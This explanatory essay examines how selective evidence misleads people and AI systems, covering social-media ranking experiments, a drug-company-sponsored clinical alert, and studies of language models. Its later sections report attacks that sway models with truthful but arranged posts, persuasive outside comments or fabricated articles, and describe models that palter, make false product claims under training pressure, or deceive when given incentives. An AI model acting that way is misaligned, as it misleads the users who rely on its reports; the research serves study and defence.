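The operator has the most influence, and the law does not yet fully address it. The July 2026 decision does not cover Google's summaries, called AI Overviews. The European Commission said that talks continued about how its principles would apply to them and to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Part of the difficulty is that the first step of the test requires the service to be distinct from search. According to Rijo, the Commission treated Google's sports results as distinct partly because they came mostly from licensed data rather than from searching the web. A summary that Google's software writes from ordinary web pages looks more like search.

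Showing that Google favours itself in the summaries would be harder still. Pew found that the summaries cited Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit most often, and Google owns YouTube. But the same three sites were the most common in the ordinary results, so the citations alone don't show favouritism.

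## Recommendation feeds and clinical alerts

When a social media user opens the app, software picks a few dozen posts from the huge number it could show her. Unlike someone using a search engine, she hasn't typed a query, so it is hard for an auditor to compare those posts with the full evidence population when nobody has said what question they should answer.

### How a feed chooses

A recommender, the software behind such a feed, typically works in three stages. It gathers candidates, such as recent posts from accounts the user follows and popular posts from accounts she doesn't. It then predicts, from her past behaviour and that of similar users, how likely she is to like, reply to or share each one. Finally, it combines the predictions into a score and puts the highest-scoring candidates at the top. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) say that the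 big platforms largely choose items they expect to generate views, clicks, watch time and other engagement.

Suppose two posts are candidates for the top place in a user's feed. The first is a neighbour's holiday photo, which the user has a 10 per cent chance of liking and a 1 per cent chance of replying to. The second insults a politician the user supports, and she has a 4 per cent chance of liking it and a 5 per cent chance of replying. If a like and a reply each count for one point, the photo scores 0.11 and the insult 0.09. If the operator makes a reply worth ten points, the photo scores 0.20 and the insult 0.54.

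The operator's aim enters most directly through those weights, but it also affects which posts can be candidates and which responses the software learns to predict. A recommender that predicts replies but not regret can't rank by regret. These choices can lead a feed to show insults even if nobody wants users to see them. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) argues more generally that ranking by engagement isn't neutral, even though no one has written a set of values into it.

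The insult example may be close to what happened on X. Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, reports that, in one study, X's feed favoured posts that clashed with users' stated values, perhaps because people reply to posts they dislike. According to *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, 715 American users took part. They installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds, and they answered a questionnaire about their values. The researchers observed the feed without changing it, so they could not test whether the replies caused the mismatch. X's former head of product later said that the platform had cut such content by a factor of ten, but outsiders cannot easily check this.

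### Fake ratings and genuine ones

An outsider who can't change a recommender's weights has to influence it through the data it receives. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which someone registers many fake accounts and submits invented ratings or reviews. The recommender might then learn, for example, that people love a bad restaurant.

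This is data poisoning, and it breaks authenticity because the customers who supposedly wrote the ratings don't exist. A simple integrity check could still miss it, since each rating came from the account named in the database and hasn't been edited since. But defenders can look for signs that the customers are fake. LoRec, one of the systems in the survey, uses a language model to estimate how likely each user is to be a fraud, and gives suspicious users less influence on the recommender's training.

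If the operator promotes the same restaurant by changing the weights, LoRec has no fake customers to detect, because every customer is real, ate there and meant what they wrote.

### Experiments on real feeds

The first large experiments on whether a feed's ranking changes people's politics mostly found that it doesn't. In studies published in 2023, academics working with Meta altered the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 American election. One team replaced the algorithm with a chronological list, while others hid reshared posts or showed people less from sources that shared their politics. According to *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026), the chronological feed changed what people saw but did not measurably change several political attitudes over three months. The other two changes had no detectable effect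 on polarisation either.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested a more targeted change to feeds in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). *Science* published the work in 2025. The researchers recruited American X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans, and 1,256 finished the ten-day experiment in summer 2024. A browser extension intercepted each feed before it reached the screen. After three days with no changes, a language model began flagging political posts that expressed at least four of eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence.

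For one group, the extension moved about 85 of these posts a day far down the average user's feed. For another, it added about eleven a day from other participants' feeds. At the end, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 to 100. People who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their own control group, and people who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs.

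Those shifts are small, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals only just exclude zero. The researchers equate each to about three years of the long rise in partisan hostility in the United States. They found no significant effect on reposts, likes or time spent on X. People felt less angry and sad while scrolling through the calmer feed, but the difference had faded by the final survey.

About 74 per cent of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, and readers who notice no effect have no reason to correct for a slant.

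"We didn't remove anything," Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University. A check for missing posts would have found no problem, because a user who kept scrolling would eventually reach the demoted posts. But people whose feeds demoted the hostile posts saw 91 per cent fewer of them than their controls did.

### X's own algorithm

Piccardi and colleagues designed their own ranking, while *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the one X was using. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid American users to stick to either the algorithmic feed ("For you") or the chronological one ("Following"). After about seven weeks, 4,965 people answered the final survey.

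Before the experiment, 24 per cent of participants used the chronological feed. Those who switched from it to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions. For example, 25 per cent of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Party loyalty and hostility to the other side didn't change.

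Switching the other way, from the algorithm to the chronological feed, had no significant effect on any of these attitudes, probably because the algorithm had already changed whom people followed. New users of the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists, and users who leave it keep following the accounts they added. If this explanation is right, the Meta result is less reassuring than it looked, because that team also switched an algorithm off for long-time users.

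Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed were unusual. The result held after the researchers reweighted their sample to match the two groups on characteristics such as age and education, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality. The effect also comes from a part of the experiment with about 1,200 people, and mainly from the Republicans and independents among them.

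The researchers also compared the first 100 posts in each kind of feed. Conservative posts made up 17 per cent of the algorithmic feed and 15 per cent of the chronological one. For posts by news organisations, the figures were 11 and 27 per cent. The chronological feed is also biased, because it favours accounts that post all day, as news organisations do, so its figures are not a neutral baseline.

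The tilt also does not show that X intended it. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found the algorithm favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.

### Longer trials and the supply of posts

Stray and colleagues ran the longest of these experiments. Their extension changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of desktop users for six months around the 2024 election, and their analysis covered 9,386 people. Participants got either the platforms' usual ranking or one of five alternatives. Two only reordered the existing posts, and the other three added or replaced posts.

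Together, the five reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations, a tiny but statistically significant effect. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees out of 100. Moving constructive posts up had no significant effect by itself, but moving them up and hostile posts down did. The team found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, or support for partisan violence. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups whose feeds had extra news or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

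The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where most people use social media, so the effect of changing a whole platform might be larger. It also changed only its users' feeds. Clementson argues that this misses a large part of the problem, because people who post learn which posts the algorithm ranks highly and write more like them. Over time, the algorithm changes which posts people write as well as which ones they see.

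This weakens any audit that compares a display with the records behind it. The personalised dashboard described earlier learned to favour short inspection reports, which tend to be the positive ones. If inspectors notice that buyers never see their long reports, they may stop writing them. The archive would then fill with short reports, and the dashboard would match it more closely every year. An auditor would measure a shrinking slant while the buyer learned less and less about the factory.

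Even a perfect measurement of the available posts would not settle what a feed is for. Users may want news, jokes or family pictures, while the owner wants to sell advertising. European law now requires outside audits of the largest platforms, but an auditor still can't say which hundred posts a person should have seen. An auditor can at least check whether a "Following" feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, but there is no comparable test for a "For you" feed.

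### The alert that a drug company paid for

A clinical alert has a narrower purpose. It appears while a doctor is treating a particular patient, and its advice either follows accepted medical practice or does not.

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free health-records software and earned part of its income from drug companies that paid it to create alerts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020) describes what the company admitted about one of these deals, with an opioid maker identified as "Pharma Co. X". In a later criminal case, the department said Purdue Pharma, which makes OxyContin, had paid Practice Fusion kickbacks to influence opioid prescribing.

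In 2013 the two companies discussed using the software to screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse, but they dropped the idea. By 2015 the opioid maker was worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses, and Practice Fusion offered an alert that could help. Its staff estimated that the alert would bring in 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue. They kept those figures out of the written proposal and explained them in person.

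The $959,700 contract took effect in March 2016. It stated that the project would follow national evidence-based guidelines and would not encourage the use of the sponsor's products. Those terms would have reassured anyone who audited the alert against its paperwork. Meanwhile, the sponsor's marketing staff were suggesting edits to the alert.

The alert went live in July 2016 in three parts. The first prompted the doctor to record a pain score. The second suggested a longer questionnaire for patients who had scored four or more out of ten at least twice in three months or had a chronic pain diagnosis. The third directed the doctor to make a follow-up plan. According to the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020), the doctor could then click a button to have the program create a treatment plan.

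The plan came from a menu of nine options, including physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery and "Opioid Therapy". The opioid entry covered both short-acting drugs and the extended-release kind that the sponsor sold. Because the options were in alphabetical order, the name-swapping test that would expose a biased flight display would have found nothing here. The slant came from listing extended-release opioids for patients who should not have been offered them, without indicating that they were a last resort.

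The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had published guidelines that March advising doctors to prefer other treatments for chronic pain, to start with immediate-release drugs if they used opioids, and to keep extended-release drugs for severe, continuous pain. People working on the alert at both companies read the guidelines and left the recommendations out.

The alerts fired about 230 million times before they stopped in the spring of 2019. Doctors who received them prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who didn't. That comparison can't show how many prescriptions the alerts caused, since a doctor with many patients in pain would see more alerts and write more opioid prescriptions anyway.

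In its admissions, Practice Fusion described no altered or forged patient records. The alert responded to the scores and diagnoses in each patient's own file, and every treatment on its menu was real. The company's chief medical officer, who had no experience prescribing extended-release opioids, had approved the sponsor's change that added them. The alert would probably have passed the usual checks of source, change and authority.

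### What certification covered, and the settlement

Practice Fusion's software had an official certificate under a voluntary federal programme for health-records systems. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History* alleges that the company obtained it dishonestly. The requirements included letting users export standard summaries of all their patients' records and using standard medical vocabularies. The department said that several versions of the software failed these requirements and that the company hid this from the certifier. Neither requirement concerns whether an alert gives good advice, so even an honestly obtained certificate would have given doctors no information about the menu.

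The company agreed in January 2020 to pay $145 million. A little over $26 million was a criminal fine and forfeited proceeds, and about $118.6 million settled civil claims. The civil claims, which remain allegations, included kickbacks for thirteen other sponsored alerts. Prosecutors deferred the criminal case on condition that the company publish documents about its conduct and have an independent body approve any sponsored alert before launch. They later accused the company of violating the agreement, which it denied. The two sides settled in March 2022 with a $200,000 fine and an eleven-week extension of the agreement, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

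### Why the alert was easier to judge

A pharmacist could have found the fault in the pain alert without reading any e-mails, by comparing its menu with public guidelines that neither company had written. The comparison would have shown that the menu offered extended-release opioids to patients who had never taken any opioid. Nobody can check a feed this way, because no outside body has published a list of the posts a user should see.

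The pharmacist's comparison would show only that the alert had lost semantic integrity, since a careless designer might have produced the same menu. Proving manipulation required the e-mails, the revenue estimates and the contract, which showed that the companies wanted more opioid prescriptions.

The criminal charges, however, were about the kickback. If Practice Fusion had designed the same menu without taking money for it, doctors would have seen the same advice, but prosecutors would have had no kickback to charge. An audit that looks only for corrupt payments would miss such a menu.

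Checking alerts against guidelines has limits too, because guidelines change and doctors sometimes have good reasons to depart from them. A vendor can also slant a whole set of alerts while keeping each one correct. Practice Fusion ran another alert programme that a vaccine manufacturer had paid for. Suppose a vendor has ten sponsored alerts, all faithful to the guidelines, and none about physical therapy because nobody will pay for one. Each alert passes the pharmacist's comparison, but a doctor with ten minutes per patient spends them on the conditions that have sponsors. To catch this, the pharmacist would have to list everything the guidelines recommend for a patient and check which recommendations have no alert.

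## Language models that read and write the evidence

The manufacturer might replace the buyer's dashboard with an assistant built on a language model. The buyer would type a question about the supplier, and the assistant would search the archive, read what it found and answer in a paragraph. A slanted selection could mislead the assistant just as it misled her. Even if nobody had slanted the selection, the assistant could mislead her through its choice of which facts to include and how to word them.

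A language model may not read much of the evidence, either. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that models with a search tool often answer from the snippets on the results page without opening the pages. Those answers were more likely to be out of date and to misstate what the cited sources contain.

### Lying with truths

*Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines an attack on language models that read evidence by two conditions. Each fragment of evidence must be locally true, meaning that it agrees with what happened. Together, the fragments must produce a "global lie" by making a false account seem more probable than the real one, or P(H_f | E) > P(H_r | E), where E is the evidence, H_f the false account and H_r the real one. The buyer's ten reports fit this definition. Each is accurate, and together they made her 99 per cent sure of a supplier that the whole archive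 counted heavily against.

The same group ran a longer study later in 2026, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026). They used tweets from six news events, including the Charlie Hebdo attack, the Sydney café siege and the Germanwings crash. Earlier researchers had labelled the tweets as non-rumours or as true, false or unverified rumours. Hu and colleagues used 4,950 items labelled true or non-rumour as source material, and 1,090 rumours labelled false or unverified as the conclusions to promote.

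For each rumour, a group of cooperating language models chose facts, wrote them up as short posts, put the posts in order and checked each one against the source tweets. No post could present the rumour as established. Another model, acting as a news analyst, then read the posts and gave an account of what had happened and its confidence in that account. The researchers showed it the rumour only after that, and asked whether the posts supported it. They did this five times per rumour with each of 14 models.

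Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumours more than 65 per cent of the time. In one case, the posts mentioned that a policeman, Ahmed Merabet, was present when the Charlie Hebdo attack began, and later that he had died. The analyst model concluded that he was the first victim, although the posts did not give the order of the deaths. In another, posts about hostages in the Sydney café appeared near a count of 13 people, and the model concluded that there were 13 hostages, although the posts did not specify what the count referred to.

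The way the facts were put together made a large difference. For the Charlie Hebdo rumours, acceptance was 77.0 per cent with the full procedure and 26.8 per cent when a single prompt did all the selecting and writing. Skipping the step that orders the posts lowered acceptance by 7.3 points, and skipping the rounds of revision lowered it by 13.5. These variants also differed in their prompts and in how many times they called a model, so the gaps don't measure the effect of arrangement alone.

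Removing a suspicious post would not have helped much. In a separate test on six small models, Hu and colleagues identified the post in each feed that raised belief most when a model read it alone. Deleting that post reversed the verdict in 15.5 per cent of feeds, and deleting another post at random did so in 4.8 per cent. When they moved the same posts into ordinary reporting about the same event, belief in the rumour did not consistently rise. The posts mostly raised belief in combination, and a filter that examines them one at a time would have no reason to reject any of them.

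### Why a second opinion didn't help

To guard against a model's mistakes, companies often run several copies and take a vote. Here, a majority of the five analysts still accepted between 59.6 and 75.0 per cent of the rumours, depending on the model family. Another model, acting as judge with the original posts and all five reports, did little better, accepting 57.7 to 69.5 per cent.

Voting corrects errors only when most of the voters are right. If five independent analysts each had a 70 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong 84 per cent of the time. These five weren't independent, since they were copies of one model reading the same posts. Someone who heard only that five analysts agreed might mistake a single feed for five pieces of evidence.

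### Two weaknesses in the study

The study's main results count unverified rumours together with false ones, and an unverified rumour can be true. One of the study's examples is the claim that the gunman in the 2014 Ottawa shooting had converted to Islam, which he had. Another, that police in Ferguson were running a smear campaign against Michael Brown, is partly a matter of opinion. So the figures show that the models treated a set of posts as support for a claim that no post in the set established, not that most of the models believed something false two times out of three. The analysts also had to answer true or false, with no way to say that the posts left the question open. This overconfidence is a smaller fault than believing lies, but it is still serious in an assistant that briefs people on breaking news.

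The other difficulty is that the analysts never saw the original tweets. They saw new posts, which the program had written from the facts in the tweets and displayed under invented publishers. An attacker on a real platform would need fake accounts to do the same. A post from an invented witness isn't authentic, even if everything in it is true. A platform might catch the attack without considering what the posts mean, by checking who runs its accounts or noticing that several of them act together.

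The experiment therefore does not test semantic manipulation, which uses only authentic data. It also does not show how many rumours the models would have accepted if the original tweets had been selected and ordered but not rewritten. An operator who wanted to mislead its own assistant wouldn't need fake accounts, because it could choose which genuine documents the model reads.

The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and newer versions did better. Claude 3 Haiku accepted 91.5 per cent of the rumours, Claude 3.5 Haiku 76.7 per cent and Claude 4.5 Haiku, the newest model in the study, 42.4 per cent. GPT-4.1 accepted fewer than GPT-4o. Today's best models may well be harder to fool this way, but this trend isn't enough to be sure. It isn't clear that better reasoning explains the improvement. Asking two of the small models to reason step by step raised acceptance by three to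 seven percentage points, perhaps because it gave them more room to infer a connection that wasn't there.

### The Grounded Monitor

Hu and colleagues also built a defence, the Grounded Monitor, which examines the step from the posts to the conclusion. The monitor must be given the claim at issue. A separate model then labels each post as establishing the claim, merely suggesting it, counting against it or being irrelevant to it. The monitor counts the posts that establish or suggest the claim, subtracts the number that count against it, divides by half the total number of posts, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. It raises an alarm if this score is at least 0.5 and no single post establishes the claim.

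For example, the claim might be that an airport has closed, and the evidence might be eight posts. Five describe delayed flights, crowded terminals and stranded passengers, one shows a plane taking off, and two are unrelated. The score is (5 − 1)/4, or 1, and none of the posts establishes that the airport has closed, so the alarm goes off. If one of the eight had quoted an official closure notice, the alarm would not have gone off.

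The alarm went off for 91.1 per cent of the misleading feeds and for 4.4 per cent of feeds that listed randomly chosen reports in chronological order. Hu and colleagues then gave the warning to four small models and let them answer "uncertain". The models' decisions improved by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points on a test with 158 rumours and 80 true claims. The smaller gains came from a version with invented names, where the models couldn't use what they already knew about the events.

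Some of those gains may just be greater reluctance to accept anything. A model counted as correct if it accepted a true claim or declined to accept a rumour, so one that refused everything would have scored 158 out of 238, or 66 per cent. With the monitor, the four models scored between 68 and 77 per cent in the version with invented names, and lower with real ones. The monitor encourages reluctance because it found a post that established the claim in only 39 per cent of the feeds about true claims. Many true conclusions rest on several facts together, and the monitor doesn't combine them. Models may also need pushing to use an "uncertain" option, since *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that models acting as judges under-use neutral verdicts.

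The monitor would not help the valve buyer detect that her ten reports were hand-picked. It tests whether a conclusion goes beyond the evidence on the screen, without checking the other ninety reports. Because no single inspection report establishes that a supplier is sound, the alarm would go off for the hand-picked reports, but it would also go off for ten reports drawn at random if most of them were favourable.

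### Persuasion without new facts

Hu and colleagues changed which facts a model saw and let it make its own arguments, while Wang and colleagues kept the facts fixed and added arguments from outsiders.

The researchers tested typed decision models, which read a case and return only a probability, an option or a score, so that other software can act on the answer. A company might use one to route support tickets. The case file often includes comments from customers or other outsiders, each labelled as external. The researchers' program wrote comments that were allowed to interpret the file but not to add a fact, contradict the file, alter the question, tell the model which answer to give or claim authority. A separate model rejected any comment that broke these rules.

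These limits make the result easy to score, because nobody has to judge the new answer on its merits. Under the earlier definition, any change of decision that doesn't come from an authorised change of fact is manipulation, even if the comment that caused it is true. If the facts and the question are the same as before, the right answer is too, so any flip of a correct decision is an error.

In one example, a film review called the film "best enjoyed by frat boys". Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, correctly scored the review as negative, at 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 4. After two comments interpreting the phrase as praise, it scored the review 2.01, which is neutral.

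Across three sets of questions, the comments flipped 75 of the 216 decisions that Jev had got right, or 34.7 per cent. An independent check found rule-breaking comments in ten of those cases, and excluding them lowers the rate to 30.1 per cent. Five smaller models that the team ran itself changed their answers on 47 to 67 per cent of the decisions tested. The best earlier attack on Jev had a higher raw success rate, but 99 of its 125 successes relied on new facts, so some of those changed answers may have been right.

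Jev was weakest on questions that needed an overall judgement about a long story. Valid flips reached 59.7 per cent on these, compared with 17.6 per cent on yes-or-no questions about a passage. Deciding whether to renew a supplier's contract is closer to the first kind of question. The attack would probably work better if a stronger model wrote the comments. On a smaller set, using one raised the rate of valid flips from 34 to 58 per cent.

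### The Provenance Gate

Telling Jev to disregard the comments, or marking them off from the rest of the file, blocked only 41 to 57 per cent of the attacks that otherwise succeeded. Wang and colleagues propose a defence, the Provenance Gate, that doesn't depend on how the model reads the comments. The software already records who wrote each entry and whether that person has authority to change the facts. The gate has the model answer again using only the original record and the authorised entries, and returns that answer. If the answer with the outsiders' comments was different, the gate withholds the change and reports it.

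An outsider's wording provably cannot affect the gate's answer, because nothing that determines that answer contains text from an outsider. The gate blocked all 75 attacks on Jev and needed at most one extra query per decision. In a test on Jev, it also let through every authorised change of fact, but with the smallest of the other models it wrongly held back almost half.

All of this assumes the record deserves trust. Wang and colleagues say the gate can't help if an attacker writes directly into the record or corrupts an authorised source. A slanted selection can defeat the gate without either. Suppose the manufacturer asks a typed decision model whether to renew the valve contract, and the record contains only the ten favourable reports that the approved rule selected. The model answers "renew". A factory engineer with no authority over the file then adds a comment that ninety other reports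 exist and that four of them describe valves bursting under test. The model changes its answer to "do not renew". The gate still returns "renew" and logs the engineer's comment as the cause of the blocked change.

The engineer is the manipulator under Wang and colleagues' definition. They recognise that the gate also stops outsiders who point out real errors, and recommend sending such comments to an authorised reviewer. That would help the engineer unless the reviewer were the manager who approved the selection rule.

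### Fabricated news and genuine news

An authenticity check works better when the evidence is fake than when it is authentic but selected. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested models that forecast events by searching a collection of 17.4 million news articles. For 500 questions whose answers were already known, they added invented articles that pointed towards a chosen answer. Among forecasts that had favoured the opposite answer, one invented article flipped 56 per cent and five flipped around 70 per cent. Some of these would have flipped anyway, since rerunning the forecaster flipped 12 per cent and adding five invented but balanced articles flipped up to 32 per cent.

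The invented articles had the same effect whether they carried the name of a major news agency or an obscure website. Restricting the search to well-known publishers stopped the attack until the researchers put a well-known publisher's name on the same articles. Lu and Zhang conclude that forecasters need sources that nobody can forge, such as signed news feeds. Ordinary integrity controls can do this, and checking for the real publisher's signature would have exposed every fake.

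The forecasters also did badly when given only genuine news. Lu and Zhang mention individual cases in which the model followed real coverage that pointed the wrong way, such as reports of a letter of apology from Volodymyr Zelensky to Donald Trump. The overall scores are consistent with this. Only 15 per cent of the events in the questions happened. One model gave them an average probability of 33 per cent without any news and 49 per cent with genuine articles. Its mean squared error rose from 0.159 to 0.250, the same as if it had answered "50 per cent" every time.

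A likely reason is that newspapers report developments that might lead to an event and seldom report that nothing has happened. A question about whether a company will go bankrupt brings up articles about its troubles. The articles are real, and their publishers could have signed every one, but together they overstate the risk of bankruptcy. The news did slightly help the model distinguish more likely events from less likely ones.

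Lu and Zhang tested only small models. Larger ones resist plain falsehoods, but evidence can still change their beliefs. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, gave seven models false claims along with invented evidence that other models had revised until it was hard to fault. Belief in the claims rose by 93 per cent on average. GPT-5's average belief in the subtlest set of claims rose from 1.94 to 3.91 on a five-point scale. *Attacks by Content* (2025) argues that software agents should, as a matter of security, fact-check what they retrieve and compare several sources. Fact-checking would confirm all ten valve reports, but comparing sources might bring in some of the missing evidence, if the agent can reach it.

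### Models that palter

A model can also mislead through what it chooses to report, even when nobody has slanted what it reads. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) borrow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. One form they include is paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Their example is an assistant that describes an investment fund's strong historical returns and leaves out its high risks.

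Researchers simulated a shop in which the assistant knew a product's features and the customer could see only the price. They compared two small open models before and after training on human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. Training made the answers more popular, with more than 80 per cent getting the top rating. It also increased paltering, or misleading people with true statements, by 57.8 per cent. The estimated loss to a customer who received a paltering answer grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale. Paltering had been about as harmful as claims without evidence before training, but afterwards it was the most harmful of the four kinds of misleading answer measured.

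The trained models also made false statements. When the cheapest product lacked the feature the customer wanted, they said it had the feature 68 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. A check against the product's data would catch those answers, but not the ones that misled with true statements.

Paltering is hard to measure and therefore hard to audit for. Human judges of the answers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance. Liang and colleagues used a language model as the judge, and it matched the majority of the human judges 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Models also have trouble with omissions in news. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) tested them on news previews that mislead by leaving something out. Ordinary models tended to pass misleading previews as fair, while reasoning models caught more of them but also flagged many honest ones.

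*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes a less noticeable fault, which it attributes to training meant to make models behave well. A model asked to report what a document contains may soften the content without telling the reader, for example by changing "confirmed" to "claims". In a summary of the valve archive, that change would present an inspector's finding of a cracked valve as an allegation.

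### Newer models

The models in *Machine Bullshit* date from early 2025 or before, and developers have since worked on the problem. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model, explains that Anthropic's definition of deception includes false impressions created "through framing, omission, or technically-true-but-misleading statements". Mythos Preview did better than any earlier Claude model tested on nearly every measure of honesty. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), reports that the later Claude Fable 5 produced dishonest summaries of code at a rate of 4.6 per cent, compared with 65.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

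That is a large improvement, although the developer chose the tests and ran them on its own models. The improvement is also in how honestly a model reports the material it is given. An honest assistant that searches the archive and finds ten favourable reports will write an honest, favourable paragraph unless it checks how many reports the search left out.

The assistant's instructions can also affect what it reports. *DecepEval* (2026) tested nine leading models on 1,532 professional tasks, each in a neutral version and in one that gave the model some reason to deceive, such as pressure or an incentive. Deception increased across the models, including those that rarely deceived in the neutral version. In the JANUS experiments, an institution's aim was enough to tilt the order and wording of facts in summaries. A manager who wants the valve contract renewed could therefore leave the archive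 and the search tool alone, add a line about the value of long-term suppliers to the assistant's standing instructions, and have a colleague approve it.

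## Laws and audits that already judge what is left out

The manager who slants the buyer's assistant breaks no security rule. If a company slanted its statements to investors in the same way, using only true facts, its shareholders could sue. Securities law, financial auditing, European platform law and American rules on health software all deal with missing information. Judging an omission requires a standard for what the reader should have seen, and each of these fields takes its standard from a different source.

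### Half-truths in securities law

Rule 10b-5(b) of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids false statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. A fact is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would care about it. The rule also forbids leaving out a material fact when the omission makes "the statements made" misleading.

The U.S. Supreme Court decided how far that second ban reaches in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored liquids in bulk, including a heavy fuel oil that typically contains close to 3 per cent sulphur. In 2016 the International Maritime Organization, a United Nations body, adopted a rule capping the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5 per cent by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers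 were renting less storage, partly because the market for that oil had declined, and its share price fell 41 per cent.

Moab, an investor, sued, arguing that Macquarie had concealed a trend that another SEC regulation, Item 303, required it to disclose. Item 303 covers known trends that are reasonably likely to affect a company's sales or income. Appeals courts disagreed about whether breaking Item 303 was enough to win such a case. According to Katten's *Supreme Court Rejects Pure Omissions Liability Under Rule 10b-5*, most had said it was not, but the Second Circuit, which covers New York, had said it was.

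The Supreme Court unanimously rejected it too. It distinguished half-truths, which "state the truth only so far as it goes", from pure omissions, where a company says nothing in circumstances that give its silence no special meaning. Rule 10b-5(b) covers only half-truths, because a court must identify a statement before it can ask which missing facts made it misleading.

If the valve dashboard were a report to investors, showing ten favourable inspections under the heading "Inspection history" would probably be a half-truth. Removing inspections from the dashboard altogether would be a pure omission, which the rule does not cover. This distinction makes some sense, because a buyer who sees no reports stays 50 per cent sure that the supplier is sound, while one who mistakes the ten for a random sample becomes 99 per cent sure.

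But silence can also mislead, as when doctors take the absence of an alert to mean that a prescription is safe. Moab and the US government argued that investors likewise read silence about important trends as a sign that there are none, because they know companies must report them. The Court answered that accepting this argument would remove the words "statements made" from the rule and turn a ban on fraud into a general duty to disclose.

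Other parts of securities law do impose such a duty. The SEC can still punish a company for breaking Item 303, and under a separate 1933 law investors can sue over required facts missing from a registration statement, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. Whether silence breaks these rules depends on a list of required disclosures that the regulator wrote beforehand. A half-truth is judged against what the company chose to say, so a cautious company can reduce this risk by saying less.

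### Fair presentation

A company's auditor gives an opinion on whether its accounts fairly present its financial position. The Second Circuit's decision in *United States v. Simon* (1969), a case against three accountants, shows that "fairly" can require more than accuracy.

Harold Roth was president of Continental Vending Machine Corporation, which lent money to an affiliate called Valley. Valley lent much of it to Roth, who used it to play the stock market. The accounts showed how much Valley owed on the last day of each financial year, and Roth's companies tended to shrink the debt shortly before then. In the year to September 1960, Valley owed $695,000 in October and $1,583,000 in April. The accounts accurately reported the year-end debt of $398,000, but not that Valley had owed about four times as much in April.

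By February 1963 Valley owed Continental $3.9 million, and it could not pay because Roth could not pay Valley. Roth and his family pledged securities to cover the debt. The auditors approved a footnote to the 1962 accounts telling readers that the securities were worth more than what Valley owed, after subtracting what Continental owed Valley. The footnote left out three important facts:

- Roth had the money.
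- The debt had grown since the end of the financial year.
- About 80 per cent of the securities were Continental's own shares and bonds, which were bound to lose value if Continental got into trouble.

The subtraction was also wrong, because Valley had already pledged Continental's IOUs to two banks. Without the subtraction, the debt was $3.9 million, backed by securities worth about $3 million. Ten days after the auditors signed, the securities were worth $395,000, and Continental soon went bankrupt.

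At the auditors' criminal trial, eight leading accountants testified that, apart from the subtraction, the footnote broke no accounting rule. Seven thought it would have been inappropriate to mention Roth's borrowing, since a balance sheet describes the company's own position and the auditors had believed that the securities covered the debt. The defence asked the judge to tell the jury that it could convict only if the auditors had wilfully disregarded accepted standards. The judge refused and told the jurors to decide whether the accounts as a whole "fairly presented" Continental's position, treating compliance with accounting standards as persuasive but not necessarily conclusive evidence. The jury convicted all three auditors, and the appeals court upheld the verdict.

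The ruling has limits. Prosecutors had to prove that the auditors knew the accounts were misleading and meant to mislead. The court agreed that an auditor doesn't normally have to find out what an affiliate did with a loan, but held that these auditors could not keep quiet about looting they knew of. It also noted that the experts had relied on professional judgement and could not cite a specific rule that settled the matter. Because of the subtraction, the accounts did not mislead people with true facts alone.

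Still, the test would change the outcome for the valve dashboard. If the auditor had to certify that the screen fairly presents the supplier's inspection record, she couldn't do so after reading the selection rule, even though no rule requires the dashboard to show the other ninety reports.

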